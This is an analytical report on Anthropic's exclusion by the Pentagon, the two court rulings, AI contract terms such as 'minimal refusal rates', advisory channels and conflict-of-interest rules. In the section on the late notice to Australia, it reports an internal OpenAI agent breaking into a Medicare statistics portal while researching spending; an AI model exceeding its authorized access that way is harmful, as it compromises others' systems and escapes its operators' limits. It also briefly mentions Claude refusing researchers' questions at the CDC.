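In March, before the courts had examined how Anthropic's model was deployed, Tillipman wrote that the company wanted to keep the power to enforce its limits. Lin found that the limits were purely contractual, so that power was weaker than it sounds. OpenAI says it runs its models only in the cloud, controls access to them, and can update the filters that check whether anyone has crossed its limits. If that is accurate, OpenAI accepted the weaker promise but may be better able to stop a forbidden use while it is happening.

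OpenAI's filters might block a use that the phrase "any lawful use" permits, and the published terms do not settle which would prevail. Hegseth's memo suggests that he would expect the "any lawful use" terms to prevail. Altman told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that good models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them", and he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the department whatever it wanted. By his account, then, the safeguard depends on OpenAI's bargaining position, which will change as other companies' models improve.

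The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" in the March amendment to OpenAI's contract can be read in two ways. It may mean only that the ban on domestic surveillance fits with existing law, in which case the ban applies even to surveillance the law allows. Or it may limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, in which case the amendment adds little, because the government has to obey the Fourth Amendment regardless of the contract. A drafter who wanted the first reading could have left the phrase out, and Tillipman thinks the structure of the published language favors the second.

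The word "intentionally" raises a different problem. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and the answer includes detailed profiles of a dozen Americans. Because the analyst did not set out to watch them, the department could say that it had not intentionally used the system for domestic surveillance, but it would still hold the profiles. This is close to the risk Amodei had raised in his emails, that Claude would gather more about Americans than anyone had asked for. Tillipman suggests either a definition of domestic surveillance that includes foreseeable by-products of this kind or a procedure for handling them, but the public language has neither. The promise about intelligence agencies is easier to check because it depends on who is using the model, not on what they intended.

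Freezing the rules "as they exist today" probably matters most for autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own weapons policy, whereas only Congress can amend a surveillance statute. Officials could still reinterpret the frozen rules.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The contract document that mentions "minimal refusal rates" suggests that the department also wanted the model itself to refuse less often. The copy that The Intercept obtained is labeled P00003, which means it is a revision of OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. A separate paper shows that OpenAI and the government agreed to a version labeled P00003 on February 6, three weeks before the classified deal.

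OpenAI says that it never agreed to the phrase. The Pentagon's denial is slightly narrower, because it covers only active contracts with the company.

Some evidence suggests that the document was the final version. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the executed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Some days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow. A mistaken release is quite possible, because agencies do send out the wrong file. But the Pentagon and OpenAI both have the signed contract, and either could have settled the question by releasing the relevant page. The February 27 update for classified networks has a section under the same heading,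 but its text is entirely blacked out.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the phrase probably means few or no safeguards. It could also mean removing refusals that make a consumer chatbot useless to a soldier, who may have ordinary reasons to ask about explosives.

### The California ruling

On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her central finding was that the government had punished the company for what it said. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words for the third point. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael,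 in his memo, had treated its conduct in the press as one reason the risk had risen.

The government answered that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term without publicizing the dispute. Lin was not persuaded, because no one had recorded a supply chain concern in the two years the restrictions had been in place, and Hegseth threatened a designation only after the dispute became public. Michael's friendly email of March 4 was also hard to reconcile with the idea that he was dealing with a saboteur.

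The timing is weaker evidence than the officials' language. In his statement of February 26, Amodei both refused the contract term and criticized the department's position, so the punishment a day later could have been a response to either. The breadth of the punishment is stronger evidence than the timing, because a department worried about one contract term had no obvious need to forbid its contractors from all business with Anthropic.

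Lin also held that Hegseth had misused the first of his two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military computer systems through a globalized technology industry. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Michael had argued that restrictive contract terms met this definition because they gave Anthropic an "operational veto". Lin replied that the statute targets covert acts, not a company's open arguments about its contract. She saw no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would turn to sabotage.

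The department had also skipped steps. The statute requires the Secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters to the committees did not discuss them. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was also negotiating with Anthropic for the department, wrote it instead. He said that a reorganization had given his office the job, but the rule had not changed. The arrangement is poor in any case, because it lets one side in a negotiation decide whether the other is a threat.

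Lin did not order the department to keep using Claude, and both sides accepted that it could choose its own suppliers. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under this statute 2-1, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. The two statutes' definitions look similar, but they differ in a few words that account for much of the difference in outcome.

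| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Acts that count | sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, extracting data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the majority |
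| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

According to the National Law Review, the majority reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" the design and operation of Claude by training it with restrictions that keep it from performing certain tasks. The majority found it irrelevant that Anthropic could not access a model after delivery, because the restrictions were already built in. It also reasoned that the word "manipulate" does not imply hostility, since people can manipulate things for good reasons. *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, in The Vanguard USA, reports that the petition for rehearing quotes the majority as defining the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control" and as concluding that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why".

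Katsas accepted that the words "adversary" and "subvert" in the statute Lin interpreted suggest hostile intent, and that she had reasonably found no such intent.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a general phrase at the end of a list should take its meaning from the specific items before it. Since "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" describe hostile or deceptive acts, "otherwise manipulate" should cover only manipulation of that kind. Under a broader reading, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforces restrictions officials dislike, even if those restrictions are lawful and the contractor applies them in good faith.

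The text gives some support to each side. Congress chose "any person" in 2018 even though an existing law used "adversary", which suggests that it wanted wider coverage. The list also includes "extract data", which a supplier can do innocently. But "any person" still has a purpose on Henderson's reading, because it would cover an American company or a rogue employee who committed sabotage. On the majority's reading, it is hard to see why Congress included "maliciously", since introducing any function into a product is a way of arranging how it operates. Henderson seems to have the better argument, though the majority's view is not unreasonable.

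The courts also disagreed on points that the wording does not explain, though they looked at largely the same events. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The D.C. Circuit majority found no causal connection between the company's safety advocacy and its exclusion, and pointed out that the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of such advocacy. Lin held that the Constitution entitled the company to notice and a chance to respond beforehand, while the majority thought a chance to respond afterwards was enough. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the majority treated the department's failure to follow the statute's advance procedures as harmless.

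They also differed in how much they trusted the department. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favor because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It relied on two pieces of evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would violate its terms. Both look weaker in light of Lin's order. The refusals she describes, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security customers. The operation may be the one Michael described to her court. If so, the record did not show whether the executive was asking about legality, ethics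 or the model's competence, and Amodei had told the department he had no objection.

Both rulings are in force for now. Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures, but the department can exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain under the 2018 law. Contractors must remove Claude when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The ban covers use "as part of the performance of the contract", and it is unclear whether this includes, for example, a contractor's payroll software that contains Claude. The National Law Review predicts that some companies will avoid the question by dropping Anthropic altogether, which would achieve part of what Hegseth demanded, without authority, in his February post.

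Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That position is hard to reconcile with a definition that could cover most software suppliers. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for such a prediction, and the court had not announced a decision by late November.

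### The case for elected control

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer says that a company is free to criticize the government or decline its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. If every supplier set its own moral limits, the armed forces' options would depend on which products they had bought, and commanders would have to learn each company's rules before planning an operation.

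This is a good argument for refusing to buy Claude but a much weaker one for punishing Anthropic. Nobody disputed the department's right to move to another supplier, and the company had offered to help it do so. A new administration may want different terms, but the argument leaves out that government officials had accepted the earlier ones in a contract, so the company did not impose them.

The argument also depends heavily on what "lawful" means. Where Congress has not said how old surveillance law applies to AI, the executive branch applies its own interpretation, which voters may never see. Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts should settle these questions. Legislation would meet the demand for elected control better than an "any lawful use" clause does, though the military would have to wait for it.

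The argument is strongest against the real-time calls for exceptions that Michael says Anthropic proposed. Nobody at a software company should decide such a request during a battle. A fixed prohibition that the vendor and the military both know in advance avoids most of this problem, although borderline cases would remain.

### The case for a maker's duty

Anthropic's side of the argument starts from the point that a product can be unfit for a legal use. The law may permit a weapon that chooses its own targets, but that does not mean Claude would choose the right ones. The developer has tested the model and knows more than the buyer about how it fails. A developer that believes its product will kill the wrong people in a particular use should not sell it for that use, even to a lawful buyer who accepts the risk, because other people will bear the consequences.

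This seems right for autonomous weapons if the claim about reliability is true. That claim can be tested, and it should no longer apply once a model is reliable enough. But in his emails, as Lin summarizes them, Amodei describes the problem in general terms and gives no error rates. The department would have found test results harder to dismiss as ideology.

The argument fits surveillance less well. Amodei raised one technical worry, about collecting too much. His larger objection was that the law had not kept up with AI, and that would hold even if Claude did the work perfectly. He may well be right, but this is a political judgment, and training a language model does not make a company especially qualified to make it. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". That is a legitimate reason not to sell something, but it is not safety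 advice, and because Anthropic offered both together, officials could not easily tell them apart.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than either side suggested. The government can keep the final say over the use of force while a company declines to sell for particular purposes, if both know the terms before anyone relies on the product. By February 2026 the department already relied on Claude, the only AI model on its classified systems, so Hegseth saw Anthropic's insistence on the old terms as an attempt to control the military, and Anthropic saw his demand for new terms as coercion.

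### What the ruling means for a developer that wants to warn or refuse

Under the majority's definition, almost every AI developer creates a supply chain risk, because training a model means arranging how it will behave. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. According to the National Law Review, ordinary software companies might also qualify if they can cut off customers for not paying or send out updates. The statute still requires the Secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. But the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a system-by-system review of Claude's uses, so these requirements may do little to restrain a determined official.

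A developer that only gives warnings keeps some protection. The majority based its decision on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, and did not hold that the department may exclude a company for its opinions. A company can therefore tell officials that its model is unfit for choosing targets and leave the decision to them. This is roughly the role Altman has accepted for OpenAI.

Refusing carries more risk, particularly if the refusal is built into the model. A trained refusal or a filter can stop a dangerous use as it happens, which a contract cannot do. But under the majority's reasoning, this more effective kind of safeguard is also the one that most clearly counts as manipulation. The developer's reasons do not matter under the majority's test, so a company gains little by showing that a refusal rests on evidence of failure rather than on politics. The definition treats a model trained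 to decline a task it usually gets wrong the same way as one trained to obstruct a war its developer opposes.

Asking questions may also become riskier for developers. An official memo cited the Anthropic executive's question about one operation as evidence of a threat, and employees at other developers will have noticed. In the California case, 38 people who work in AI told the court that the government's actions would chill debate among those who best understand how the technology could go wrong. They have an interest in the outcome, and one episode does not show that engineers have stopped speaking up. Still, the department's contracts ask developers for advice on risk, and its treatment of Anthropic gives them a reason to word that advice carefully.

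How much these measures deter a company depends on how much it can afford to lose. Anthropic estimated that together they would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue, but the D.C. Circuit noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller developer that depends on defense contracts could not take the same risk, and would probably either accept the government's terms without comment or stay out of military work.

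## How developers give the government safety advice, formally and informally

The Pentagon asks developers for safety advice in the contracts it uses to buy their models. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed in July 2025 to provide it. When the CDAO announced the awards, it presented them as a way to speed up the military's adoption of AI. Outsiders did not learn what else the companies had promised until September 2026, when The Intercept described more than 400 pages of contract documents. It had obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets anyone request federal records.

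### What the 2025 contracts ask for

All four contracts provide for "information sharing" in both directions. The department may brief the companies on military missions, threats and its plans for AI, and give them test data based on military tasks. In return, the companies comment on the department's AI strategies, brief it on how their models perform and project where the technology is going. Their engineers and policy experts also join tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined crisis. Google agreed to lead seminars on responsible AI and to report on how adversaries use the technology.

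The part closest to safety advice is a promise of "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". Each developer is to predict what might go wrong with its next models, so that the department can "avoid strategic surprise". This request is sensible because the government cannot test a model it does not have, while the developer may have known for months that an early version invents sources or ignores instructions.

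A forecast could satisfy this wording and still be of little use. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that developers' forecasts so far have contained little evidence and have focused on an AI arms race and speculative threats to human existence. A commander could do more with a prediction of how often a particular version of a system will misread a particular kind of report. The Intercept's account doesn't mention a standard of evidence for the forecasts, or any requirement that someone sign them or that an official reply.

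Such terms may exist in the parts the government withheld. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables whose descriptions the government redacted, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026 has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. None of the released Google or xAI documents has such a section, though the government had not yet produced those companies' contracts for classified networks.

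Even a signed document does not always settle what the parties agreed. When The Intercept asked about the disputed "minimal refusal rates" text, Trevor Tiedeman, an aide in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He promised a full explanation, then stopped responding.

### What makes advice formal

US law has no general category of formal advice, so the duties that apply depend on how a developer gives it. A contract can require the company to deliver a risk report, and a government appointment subjects the appointee to ethics rules. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 covers groups of outside advisers.

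In the Congressional Research Service report *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) trace the law to a worry that advisory committees had multiplied and that nobody could see what they did. The Senate committee behind the bill feared that, without public scrutiny, advisers could sway officials against the public interest. The government reported 1,021 such committees in fiscal year 2023.

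In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Judge Trevor McFadden of the US District Court for the District of Columbia divided the Federal Advisory Committee Act's definition of an advisory committee into four parts. There must be a committee or similar group. A statute, the president or an agency must have established it, or the president or an agency must "utilize" it. Its purpose must be to give the executive branch advice or recommendations. At least one member must not be a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee.

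Under the current rules, which date from December 2025, a group that meets this definition must have a public charter and a fair balance of viewpoints (eCFR, *Federal Advisory Committee Management*, 2025). The agency must normally announce each meeting at least seven days ahead, and it must send an official to attend. It must also review the members' interests for conflicts. Detailed minutes must list who was present and what they discussed, and the chair must certify them within 90 days. The certification covers only the minutes, so it helps show what the committee advised but not whether the advice was right.

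A committee can meet in private if the agency head gives written reasons that fit one of the exemptions in the open-meetings law, but it must keep minutes of the closed session. The law does not cover the CIA's committees, and the Director of National Intelligence can exempt others on national security grounds.

These rules do not cover an official's meetings with one person, or with a small group of experts that neither meets regularly nor makes collective recommendations. An older version, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), exempted meetings where the official sought advice from attendees "on an individual basis and not from the group as a whole". It makes sense to treat committees differently. A committee's recommendation carries weight because it looks like the settled view of a field, so the public has an interest in knowing who picked the members. Requiring officials to publish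 a notice a week before phoning an engineer would discourage such calls.

If the Pentagon invited all four developers to an exercise about a targeting model that starts to fail, and each company gave its own view, the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) probably would not apply. It probably would apply if the companies met every month and adopted joint recommendations. Officials might hear the same warnings either way, but the law would require minutes only in the second case.

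The exclusion for individuals matters more in AI than in most fields because few companies build the leading models. In early 2026, when Claude was the only AI model on the department's classified systems, one executive's opinion could easily have had more influence than a committee's.

An agency cannot avoid federal advisory law just by giving an advisory group a different label. In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright formed a Climate Working Group of five scientists, and his department argued that they had met only to "exchange facts or information", which the rules allow. Judge William Young rejected that argument in September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025). In January 2026 he ruled that the department had acted unlawfully, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026).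 Two advocacy groups brought the case. Enforcement depends on outsiders who learn that a group exists and can afford to sue, and they would struggle to detect a series of private conversations.

### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

McFadden's case concerned the most prominent US advisory body on military AI, a commission that Congress created in 2018 to advise lawmakers and the president. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. EPIC, a privacy organization that sued the commission, lists Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle, and Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon Web Services, among the commission's 15 members. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google's cloud business also served. All four companies later signed the Pentagon's classified-network agreements of May 2026. Other members came from universities, research institutes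 and government, and the vice chairman, Robert Work, was a former deputy secretary of defense.

In its first year the commission received more than 100 briefings and held dozens of meetings, all closed to the public. A commentator quoted by Lawfare complained that outsiders knew only that the members had met and discussed the subject. EPIC sued the commission in September 2019, and that December Judge McFadden ruled that it was an agency and therefore had to answer FOIA requests.

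The government then used this ruling to argue that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. It also argued that the members were permanent part-time federal employees, which would have put the commission outside FACA. McFadden rejected both arguments on June 1, 2020. In the law that created the commission, Congress had exempted a separate commission on cyberspace from FACA, but not this one. The members had other jobs, met irregularly and served a body with an end date, so he considered them temporary and intermittent employees. He quoted a 1993 appeals court opinion that FACA would be "rather easy to avoid" if agencies could put private citizens on the payroll for two days and call them government staff.

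McFadden ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its records. The full commission had held five closed meetings before he ruled. EPIC later obtained emails from Schmidt, Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore, and learned that Schmidt had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure. The commission approved its final report in March 2021 after a series of public meetings. EPIC settled the case that July (EPIC, 2021).

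The report recommended risk assessments and an independent auditor for AI systems, but EPIC criticized it for proposing no substantive legal limits and not endorsing a ban on autonomous weapons. Openness let critics see who had made the recommendations and some of the material they had used, but it did not get EPIC the recommendations it wanted. The commission also dealt with general policy, so nobody would have gone to it to warn that a particular version of a model was misreading drone footage.

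### Executives in uniform: Detachment 201

The government can also make an industry adviser one of its own officials, for example as a special government employee, who does temporary work for up to 130 days a year. Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain that these employees must use their own best judgment on the government's behalf, whereas a "representative" on an advisory committee may speak for a particular point of view. When a representative speaks for a company, officials at least know whose view they are hearing.

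The Army has gone further and commissioned executives as officers. U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) announced Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps, in which senior technology executives serve part-time in the Army Reserve as advisers. The first four, who became lieutenant colonels in June 2025, were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had left OpenAI and was advising Thinking Machines Lab.

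Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the four executives would not step back from their companies' business with the Defense Department, and found "virtually no systemic oversight" of possible conflicts of interest. Most of the officials it interviewed liked the idea of commissioning such people but thought the Army had handled it badly. The Army said the new officers would make no purchasing decisions, and Defense One (2025) reported that Army lawyers would work out what counted as a conflict.

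The rules were much stricter a year later, when the Army added executives from the internet company Cloudflare and the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, along with a co-founder of Facebook's AI research arm. According to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), members must now recuse themselves from any matter that affects their financial interests and file a confidential financial disclosure. They take ethics training every year and have no part in choosing vendors. Lawyers review each task the Army gives them. Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026) reported that the Navy plans a similar scheme.

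The Army knows who its advisers are, what they own and what it has asked them to do. The public knows far less, because the advisers' disclosures are confidential and the Army has described their work only by subject, such as munitions supply chains, investment in industry, autonomous systems and defense against drones. The Army has not said whether the advisers must put their advice in writing.

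Recusal also keeps some of the most useful knowledge out of this channel. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said that Sankar cannot deal with AI programs in his reserve role and has instead helped manage talent. This is the right rule for a Palantir executive, but it prevents someone who knows Maven's software very well from warning the Army about it as an officer. Any such warning has to come through Palantir's contract or in conversation. Sam Pullara, one of the 2026 recruits, said the Army needs people who can judge a technical design in the morning and "advise a general in the afternoon". Even if a lawyer approves the subject of that meeting beforehand, the conversation may move to other subjects.

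FACA probably does not cover Detachment 201 as long as its members advise individually. If the Army asked them for a joint recommendation, it would have to argue that FACA's exception for permanent part-time employees applies to reserve officers. That argument would be stronger than the one McFadden rejected, because the officers' commissions have no obvious end date, but he read the exception narrowly.

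### Placed engineers and private conversations

The engineers whom OpenAI may place with military staffs will often be the first from the company to see a model fail at real work. An analyst might show an engineer a summary that left out a crucial sentence, and the engineer might say not to trust the model with reports in that format. This is good safety advice, specific and immediate, but it may never be written down, and one of the two people will probably move to another post within a few years. The oversight section of OpenAI's February amendment may require engineers to report such faults, but it is redacted, so outsiders cannot know.

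Conversations between executives and senior officials are just as hard to reconstruct, as the Anthropic dispute showed. Judge Lin could read Dario Amodei's emails to Emil Michael, but the claim that Anthropic's leaders proposed real-time calls at a meeting comes from Michael's account. Michael's memo also cited an Anthropic executive's question about a military operation, and she could not establish what the executive had meant by it.

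A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to the government, whether in writing or in private conversation. But an executive who is vague, mistaken or too optimistic does not normally break it.

### The late notice to Australia

A civilian case from 2026 involved both a written warning and a missed conversation. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards. The portal held aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

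Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

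OpenAI said it had spent the time before the email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Australian government caused some of the later delay. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. A government minister admitted this could be handled better. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Sam Altman had conceded that OpenAI's procedures were not good enough.

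Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on September 1, about three weeks after OpenAI identified the breach. He did not mention it, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). It is unclear whether he knew. An informal warning at that meeting would have reached a senior minister nine days before the email reached an unattended inbox, and would probably have been better in this case. But the email described the fault precisely and offered supporting evidence, and because it was in writing, parliament could later follow its progress almost hour by hour.

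### What informal advice gains and loses

The table compares the channels as they usually work. A contract or a separate law can add duties that it does not show.

| Channel | Written record | Named author | Duty of accuracy | Disclosure of interests | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts and briefings under the 2025 contracts | Contract exists; unclear how much of the advice is in writing | The company | Set by the contract; no standard made public | None made public | Through FOIA, with redactions |
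| FACA committee | Minutes required, even for closed meetings | Committee, with members listed | Chair certifies the minutes, not the advice | Agency reviews members' interests | Open unless the agency gives reasons to close |
| Detachment 201 | Lawyers review each task; no known duty to record the advice | The officer | An officer's general duties | Yes, but confidential | General subjects only |
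| Placed engineers | Whatever daily work leaves behind | Often nobody | Set by the contract, if at all | Employer is known; no known separate filing | Almost none |
| Incident notices | Yes | Company or its security team | Depends on contract and law | Sender's interest is usually obvious | If the government or company releases them |
| Private calls and meetings | Only if someone takes notes | Known to those present | Ban on knowing falsehoods | None required | Almost none |

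Speed is the best argument for the informal channels. An engineer who notices that a model has started to mislabel vehicles should tell the operator at once, and a committee that announces its meetings a week ahead is too slow for that.

People also speak more freely when the conversation isn't recorded. An engineer might tell a colonel that the new version is worse at Arabic than the old one. In a written report edited by the company's lawyers, the same point might become a statement that performance varies across languages. People can be even more cautious on a public committee, because their competitors are listening. But informal remarks can still be used later. The executive's question was informal too, and it ended up in Michael's memo.

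The need to discuss classified details is a weaker reason for not keeping a record. It is a good reason not to publish one, but the military writes classified documents every day, and even FACA requires minutes of meetings closed to the public.

Unrecorded advice causes the most trouble after something has gone wrong. The developer may say that it warned the department, while the official remembers a general remark about the model's limits, and both may be sincere. Without a record, an investigator cannot tell whether the developer failed to warn or the government failed to act, and the two failures need different remedies. The telephone conference on the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch is known in detail largely because a presidential commission later questioned the participants, and most calls never get that scrutiny.

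An unrecorded warning also tends to stop with the person who heard it. A warning phoned to an under secretary may never reach the program office or the system's operators, and it does not pass to the next official. Michael could read the terms his predecessors had accepted from Anthropic, but not anything the company had told them only by phone.

A developer can call an official first and send a one-page note the same day, classified if necessary. The note could name the model version, the fault, the evidence and the person giving the warning, and the official could add what they decided to do. This would take perhaps an hour, but neither side may want the note. An official who keeps using the system would have an unheeded warning on file, and the developer would have described a fault in its own product in words that a court, a competitor or an angry official could later quote.

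## Conflicts of interest when the builder assesses its own system

A developer that warns the Pentagon about a fault in its own model may lose money, because officials may respond by postponing a purchase, suspending the system or turning to a competitor. Even an honest company may interpret unclear evidence in its own favor, and outsiders will have trouble telling when it has. US procurement law has dealt with this problem for decades, mostly among consultants and engineering firms, but its rules fit AI developers badly.

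### Three kinds of organizational conflict

An organizational conflict of interest exists when a contractor's other business could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage over competitors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears many disputes over federal contract awards, sorted these conflicts into three kinds in a 1995 decision. Congress used the same three in a 2022 law that ordered an update of the rules. The Defense Department and two other agencies proposed that update in January 2025. Their proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), defines each kind.

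A company has impaired objectivity when it has a financial or other incentive to give the government less than impartial advice. A developer that forecasts its own model's risks, as the four companies with 2025 Pentagon contracts agreed to do, clearly has such an incentive. If it forecasts that the next version will misread drone footage at night, it gives the government a reason not to buy that version. The company can mislead its customer without lying, because its engineers decide which tests to run, how many errors count as a pattern and whether to call the result a limitation or a defect, and each decision can slightly favor the company.

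Biased ground rules arise when a company working on one government contract influences the requirements or selection criteria for another. The Intercept reported that the 2025 contracts have the developers "inform" the Pentagon's AI strategy. If a developer's model is unusually good with long documents, the company might sincerely advise that the military needs this ability, and a year later the Pentagon might require it of every bidder. Safety tests carry the same risk, since a developer will naturally think well of a test that its own model passes.

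Unequal access to information occurs when the government gives one company information that would help it win a contract and that other bidders lack. The four developers may receive such information under their contracts, including military briefings and test data. A developer with the test problems can train its model on them or on similar ones. The model may then score well without being any better at the real job, so the access can spoil a safety test as well as being unfair to competitors. All four developers have this access, so it mainly disadvantages companies outside the group.

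The 2025 proposal distinguishes such access from the "natural advantage" a company gains from what it learns by doing the work. Much of what a developer knows about military users is this kind of advantage, and the government has no reason to take it away.

### What the rules forbid, and what they let pass

The current rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026). They have hardly changed since the 1960s, according to Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*, so lawyers take much of their guidance from decisions by GAO and the Court of Federal Claims. The subpart aims to keep contractors out of conflicting roles that might bias their judgment and to prevent unfair competitive advantage. It sets limits for particular kinds of work, but a developer that assesses its own model can fall outside most of them.

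One regulatory limit bars a company from supplying a system if it also provides systems engineering and technical direction for it, which includes setting specifications and judging test data. In the regulation's example, a company that directs the engineering of a submarine's powerplant cannot sell the Navy parts for that powerplant, though it can sell parts for the rest of the submarine. But the limit covers only companies without overall responsibility for developing or producing the system, so it does not apply to the builder.

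A company that helps write a work statement, the description of what the government wants to buy, usually may not supply the product. This limit has three exceptions: the company is the only source, it took part in the design and development, or more than one contractor helped with the statement. A leading AI developer could often claim the second exception, and four developers advising the Pentagon together could claim the third. General advice on strategy may fall outside the limit, which covers only material that leads "directly, predictably, and without delay" to a work statement.

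The regulation doesn't ban developers from selling what they develop, because the government normally hires the companies that have done the most advanced work, and those companies can start production sooner than anyone else. It treats this advantage as unavoidable and therefore fair. The exemption is sensible as a rule about competition, since a ban would discourage good companies from doing development work, but it doesn't make a developer's judgment of its own product any more impartial.

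A third limit bars a contractor from evaluating its own bids, or a competitor's, without safeguards for objectivity. This limit applies only to bids, however, and much safety advice concerns systems that the military already uses.

Contracting officers can still act on conflicts that the specific limits miss, because the subpart directs them to apply common sense to each case. Before awarding a contract they must "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" any significant conflict. The regulation does not define these verbs, but their usual meanings differ:

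- To avoid a conflict, the government keeps the conflicting task out of the contract or bars the company from later work that would benefit from it. Any such bar must end on a set date or at an identifiable event.
- To neutralize one, it removes the effect, for example by giving every bidder the briefing that one company has already had.
- To mitigate one, it reduces the risk, often with a firewall that keeps employees on one contract from sharing information with those on another.

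A firewall works much better against unequal access to information than against impaired objectivity. A developer can bar its risk forecasters from speaking to its sales staff, but both groups work for the company that profits from sales, and many of them probably own its shares.

The government can also waive a conflict-of-interest rule if the agency head or a senior delegate decides that applying it would not serve the government's interest. The request must be in writing and describe the extent of the conflict. If a model has no good substitute, officials may well have to choose between granting a waiver and going without the model.

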